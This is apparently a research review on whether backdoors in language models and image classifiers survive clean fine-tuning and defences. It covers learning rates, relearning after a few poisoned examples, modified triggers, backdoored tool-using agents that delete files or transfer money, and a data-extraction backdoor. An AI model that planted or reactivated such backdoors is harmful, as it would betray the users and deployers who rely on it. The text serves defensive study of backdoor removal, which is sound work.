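In smaller language models, backdoor survival can differ a lot even when the clean training is nearly identical. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* compares a trigger designed to resist fine-tuning with three simpler attacks. The designed trigger and both versions of BadNet make the model answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" to a triggered film review. The third simpler attack, BadEdit, follows the setup of an earlier study, so its target output may be different. The user then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 clean reviews from SST-2 for three epochs. The table gives the ASR of the simpler attacks before and after this step, in percent.

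| Attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 → 70 | 87 → 4 | 46 → 0 |
| BadNet, optimised trigger | 100 → 91 | 100 → 77 | 100 → 4 |
| BadEdit | 69 → 48 | 49 → 53 | 53 → 54 |

The attacker chose the words of the optimised trigger to make the backdoor as easy to learn as possible. This attack had an ASR of 100% in all three models at release, but its ASR ranged from 4% to 91% after the same clean training. BadEdit, which changes selected weights directly, had a lower ASR at release, but that ASR did not fall in the two larger models. The initial ASR was therefore a poor predictor of which backdoors would survive.

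The user fine-tuned on only 15,000 reviews, counting repeats, compared with about 200,000 in Kurita and colleagues' default run on BERT. BadNet fully survived the longer BERT run when the attacker had the user's data, but almost disappeared from the two larger language models. The language-model study does not report its learning rate and did not vary the rate or the number of clean reviews, so its results do not show what caused the difference.

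Further fine-tuning on mathematics and programming reduced the optimised trigger's ASR to 15% in the smallest model and 29% in Llama, but in the 1.5B Qwen model the ASR rose from 4% to 17%. The training data for the two larger models also included 2,000 clean sentiment examples to stop them from forgetting that task.

Such examples can protect a backdoor along with the ordinary task. With the trigger designed to resist fine-tuning, the 1.5B model's ASR was 67% after training on mathematics and programming alone, and 100% when the user added the 2,000 sentiment examples. The added examples may have stabilised weights that the backdoor shared with sentiment analysis. More clean data therefore does not always remove more of a backdoor, and the effect also depends on which task the data teach.

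### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

The clearest learning-rate comparison in a large language model comes from *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, which studies targeted backdoor removal rather than ordinary fine-tuning on data without triggers. Its method is for a defender who knows one trigger and suspects there are others. The defender inserts the known trigger into some ordinary texts and leaves the rest of each text unchanged, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger.

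The researchers planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, each triggered by its own sequence of three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two changed the text to capitals or lower case, two made the tone positive or negative, and two produced a fixed sentence. They then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time and measured what happened to the other seven.

Each removal run had 20 updates at a learning rate of 0.00003, with batches of 1,024 texts. One per cent of the texts, or about 200 in the whole run, contained the known trigger followed by a harmless continuation. A control run on about 84 million tokens of the same kind of data without triggers left all the backdoors' ASRs unchanged. A few triggered texts can therefore lower ASRs when the same amount of clean training does not. The control does not show that longer clean training would fail, because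 its cumulative learning rate was below 0.0006, compared with 0.15 in Zhan and colleagues' supervised stage.

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. Training the model to ignore the German trigger, or either trigger that changed the case, also suppressed the French backdoor. But removing the backdoor that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact, and backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence usually survived the removal of others.

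The researchers then varied the learning rate while removing either the French or the positive-tone backdoor. As the rate rose, the average ASR of the other backdoors fell steadily. This resembles the pattern in BERT, but the cause may be different. A higher rate could disturb all backdoors, or it could make a model that learns to ignore one trigger more likely to ignore the others. Distinguishing between these explanations would require clean control runs at the same higher rates, but the comparison includes only removal runs.

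Whether a higher learning rate harms the model's general ability is also uncertain. At the default rate, scores on three tests of this ability stayed within about a point of the control's, but the researchers do not report these scores for the other rates.

A defender who doesn't know any triggers could still use the method by planting a backdoor and then removing it. The researchers tested part of this idea on Gaperon, a family of models whose makers planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing a lower-case backdoor planted later also weakened the French and German ones. A real attacker's backdoor might weaken less, because all the triggers planted in the main experiments had the same three-word form.

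### A backdoor that gained from more epochs

In one attack, longer fine-tuning made the backdoor more useful to the attacker. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained models to repeat questions from their training data when given a special instruction (*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, 2025). After a user fine-tunes such a model on private data, the attacker can send it the instruction and recover questions from that data.

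The user's training supplies the information the attacker wants. In the default setup, the user fine-tuned on 5,000 examples for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. The researchers compared each output with the most similar training question and measured how much of the two texts matched from the first word onwards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average match was 29.8% with the backdoor and 13.4% without it. The best match among ten outputs averaged 63.5% with the backdoor and 27.4% without it.

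The matches generally improved as fine-tuning increased from one to ten epochs, with smaller gains after seven or eight. The learning rate and the number of examples stayed the same in this test. More epochs help the model memorise the user's questions, so some improvement might also occur in a model without the backdoor. The results do not show that the link between the special instruction and the attacker's behaviour became stronger.

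The clean training also put little pressure on that link. With a batch size of 48, ten epochs on 5,000 examples give about 1,050 updates and a cumulative learning rate of at most about 0.01. The cumulative learning rate in Zhan and colleagues' supervised stage was about 15 times as high. A higher learning rate or much longer training might weaken the instruction's effect, but it could also make the model memorise more.

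The attack depends on fine-tuning that calculates the loss on the user's questions as well as on the answers, which teaches the model to reproduce both. Many training programs do this. When the researchers calculated the loss only on the answers, the average match fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for a model without the backdoor that was trained on both questions and answers.

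## Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

A model can stop responding to its trigger while its weights still hold much of the backdoor. Suppose the trigger adds 8 to the score of the attacker's label, and the correct label normally leads by 5, so the attack succeeds. If clean fine-tuning cuts the trigger's contribution to 4, the correct label leads again. The attack success rate on such inputs drops to zero, but half of the trigger's effect remains, and a little training on triggered examples could push it back above 5.

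This matters to anyone who chooses a learning rate by ASR alone. If a moderate rate cuts the contribution to 4 and a high rate cuts it to 0, both models have the same ASR. The moderate rate probably reduces accuracy less, so it looks like the better choice. The difference appears only if someone later trains the model on poisoned data.

### Poisoning a cleaned model again

Sha and colleagues looked for such remnants by repeating the original attack on models that had lost their backdoors. Super-fine-tuning had cut the ASR of a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 95.4% to 7.3%. With triggers in 10% of the training data, they restored it to 93.5% within two epochs, whereas a never-poisoned model needed seven to reach a similar ASR. With triggers in 1% of the data, models cleaned by various defences took three to six epochs to pass 81.9%, the ASR that the never-poisoned model reached after 15.

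Super-fine-tuning reaches a learning rate of 0.1, so even a rate that high may have left part of the backdoor in place. However, the test lacks a control model that was never poisoned but also went through super-fine-tuning. This control would show whether high rates simply make a model learn any new pattern faster.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the super-fine-tuned model had an ASR of 2.3% after three epochs, compared with 76.3% for a model treated with another defence, ABL. But ABL left the BadNets ASR at 89.6% in the same paper's main comparison, so the 76.3% may reflect a backdoor that ABL had not removed.

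Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used far fewer poisoned images. They trained each cleaned CIFAR-10 model for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 on 1,000 images, of which only one to ten carried the trigger, depending on the attack. They kept the number low because with BadNets, for example, ten such images would also have raised the ASR of a model that had never been poisoned.

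The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for ResNet-18, averaged over BadNets, Blended, SSBA and Label-Consistent. The last column gives the range across the four attacks.

| Defence | Method | ASR after defence | ASR after retraining | Range after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | Removes suspicious neurons | 1.5 | 83.9 | 54.9–100 |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes with sharpness-aware steps | 3.0 | 87.3 | 72.2–100 |
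| BTI | Reconstructs the trigger and trains against it | 1.5 | 92.1 | 68.6–100 |
| FST | Resets the last layer and shifts the features | 0.7 | 93.9 | 85.5–100 |
| I-BAU | Trains against artificial triggers | 2.9 | 98.3 | 94.0–100 |
| Exact purification | Trains on the real trigger with correct labels | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.4–4.9 |
| None (never poisoned) | – | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.2–8.1 |

The first five defences all reduced the average ASR to 3% or below, but retraining on a few triggered images restored most of the backdoor. FST had the lowest ASR of the five before retraining and one of the highest afterwards, so ASR before retraining poorly predicted ASR after it.

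Relearning was less complete in some other networks. After FT-SAM, for instance, the Label-Consistent backdoor's attack success rate returned to 97.9% in ResNet-18 but only to 18.0% in ResNet-50 and 12.2% in DenseNet-161.

Exact purification needs the real trigger, which a defender rarely has. Its resistance to retraining may come from removing the backdoor more thoroughly, or from teaching the model to ignore that particular trigger, which the retraining then has to undo.

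In newer tests, Zhu and colleagues retrained models cleaned by ANP, BTI and a third defence, SAU, and the ASR rose above 80% in most cases. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After two pruning defences, 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. That comparison does not include a never-poisoned LLaVA, which might also have learned the backdoor from 50 examples.

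### How far the weights had moved

Min and colleagues attribute the fast relearning to cleaned models that stay too close to the backdoored one. They tested this by mixing the two sets of weights:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × cleaned weights

The mixture is the cleaned model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. As t fell from 1, the ASR for most defences passed 20% at some point below t = 0.5, but after exact purification it stayed low until t fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. Clean accuracy barely changed as t varied, so a user could not tell from accuracy how close a model was to regaining its backdoor.

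This measures how far the weights moved in one direction, not the total distance they moved, so a high learning rate may not help remove the backdoor if most of the movement is at right angles to it.

Min and colleagues then designed a defence, path-aware minimization (PAM), that pushes the weights in the useful direction. For each update, it steps part of the way back towards the backdoored model, computes the gradient there on clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, and applies that gradient to the current weights. A longer step back moves the weights further from the backdoored model. The table shows its effect on the Blended backdoor, in percent.

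| Length of the step back | Clean accuracy | ASR after PAM | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 93.6 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 92.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Raising the step length from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered the ASR after PAM by only about one point, but it lowered the ASR after retraining by ten. It also reduced accuracy by 1.6 points, which a user who looked only at the ASR after PAM would have had little reason to accept.

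PAM depends on reconstructing the trigger well, and Zhu and colleagues argue that this limits its effectiveness against some attacks. None of the defences tested was plain fine-tuning, and Min and colleagues did not test how different learning rates affected relearning.

### Modified triggers

An attacker may not need to retrain the model to reactivate the backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, left the cleaned weights alone and made small changes to the trigger. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, this raised the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 4.4% to 96.0% for models cleaned with FT-SAM and from 2.4% to 96.5% for those cleaned with FST.

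However, the same technique reached 85.0% on CIFAR-10 models that had never been poisoned, compared with an average of 93.9% on cleaned ones, so most of the effect on CIFAR-10 does not require a backdoor. The gap was much larger on Tiny ImageNet, with 39.8% on never-poisoned models and 71.0% on cleaned ones, which is better evidence that the cleaned models retained something of the backdoor.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also compared the models' internal activity on triggered images. They scored the activity of the neurons most involved in the backdoor from 0, as in a never-poisoned model, to 1, as in the backdoored one. FST scored notably high and FT-SAM relatively low, although FST had the lower ASR. FT-SAM changes the weights of backdoor neurons more than ordinary fine-tuning does, so its lower score would fit the idea that larger changes remove more of the traces. But the two defences differ in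 too many ways to attribute the gap in scores to the size of the weight changes.

### Overwriting one backdoor with another

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's recognition of a trigger separately from the action that follows. The model was Qwen3-8B, acting as an agent that uses software tools. The triggers included a city, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request, and the actions included deleting files and transferring money. During poisoning, the agent also learned to announce the trigger, for example with "Magic location detected!", so the researchers could count announcements as well as harmful actions.

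The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, as in the test on the Gaperon models. The second backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of 115 experiments. In the other 100, it erased the original in 56, left it intact in 15 and left it partly working in 10. In the remaining 19, which Huang and colleagues call rerouted, the agent usually still announced the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action.

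An ASR test would therefore have passed 75 of the 100 models, and 19 of those still recognised the trigger. In eight of those 19, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. An ASR test for the original action would have missed this because it counts only the action the tester expects.

After the defender also trained away the second backdoor, the original backdoor's ASR was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, though these runs over-represent backdoors that the second one had already weakened or erased. The procedure may work less well in other settings. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried a similar procedure on a model that retrieves documents for a search agent, and the original backdoor persisted after the defender's own backdoor was gone.

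Huang and colleagues also looked inside an agent that behaved normally after both steps. They estimated which words each layer made more likely in the output. When the agent was given the original trigger, the final layers promoted a normal answer, but words associated with the backdoor were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers.

It is unclear how much risk these traces carry. Similar words were prominent in the backdoored agent even when it was given a harmless address and behaved normally, so their presence does not mean that the agent is close to misbehaving. The method was also calibrated on examples from the backdoor and its removal, which may have made such words more visible, and the published comparison does not include an agent that was never poisoned.

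All the removal runs used the same schedule, with two epochs for each step and normally a learning rate of 0.00003, so they cannot show whether a higher rate would have erased more of the original backdoors or left fewer traces.

### When behaviour may be enough

For many users, the model's behaviour on triggered inputs may be what matters. If they keep the weights private and never train on untrusted data, an attacker cannot poison the model again. If the backdoor also no longer fires, nobody can exploit the model's faster relearning, and removing the remaining traces would not be worth losing several points of accuracy. Modified triggers are still a threat, but models that were never poisoned have much of the same weakness.

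The argument is weaker if the model will be fine-tuned again, even on clean data. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) tested another attack that fine-tuning is meant to activate. In a ResNet-18, the ASR of a BadNets backdoor rose from 0.07% at release to 94.1% after the user fine-tuned the model on clean data. These figures do not apply to a backdoor that a user has weakened by ordinary training. Shin and Park mention that ordinary unlearned backdoors also often partly returned after further fine-tuning, but they give no figures. In Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, the ASR sometimes rose during reinforcement learning, mostly by amounts too small to interpret.

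A user who plans to train the model further should at least repeat any attack success rate test afterwards. Remaining traces of the backdoor are a greater concern if the new data come from the public web or from customers, or if the user publishes the weights for others to train.

### Testing whether larger steps remove the traces

The nearest existing test is of unlearning, which tries to make a language model forget particular texts. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate from 0.000003 to 0.000006 in a six-billion-parameter model. With the simplest unlearning method, accuracy on the texts to be forgotten fell from 78.9% to 65.4% at the lowest rate and to 58.2% at the highest. One round of training on those texts often brought accuracy back to about 77%, so the greater forgetting at higher rates was mostly reversible.

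When Xu and colleagues repeated the unlearning many times, at learning rates up to 0.00003, some models did not recover, but these models had also lost much of their ordinary ability. The results may not apply to backdoors, because clean fine-tuning, unlike unlearning, does not train directly against the unwanted material.

A direct experiment would start with a backdoored model and an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned, and fine-tune copies of both on the same clean data at several learning rates. Each backdoored copy would train until its ASR reached the same low level, and all runs would finish at the same low learning rate so that accuracy could recover. The researchers would then train every copy on the same few triggered examples, with identical settings, and record the ASR after each update.

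If larger learning rates remove the traces of the backdoor, the copies cleaned at high rates should relearn it about as slowly as matching copies that were never poisoned learn it. If larger rates change only the behaviour, all the backdoored copies should relearn it equally fast. Teaching each copy an unrelated new trigger would show whether high rates make models quicker to learn triggers in general. Training another set of copies only on more clean data would show whether the ASR rises again without new poison, which is what matters to users whose models won't be poisoned again.
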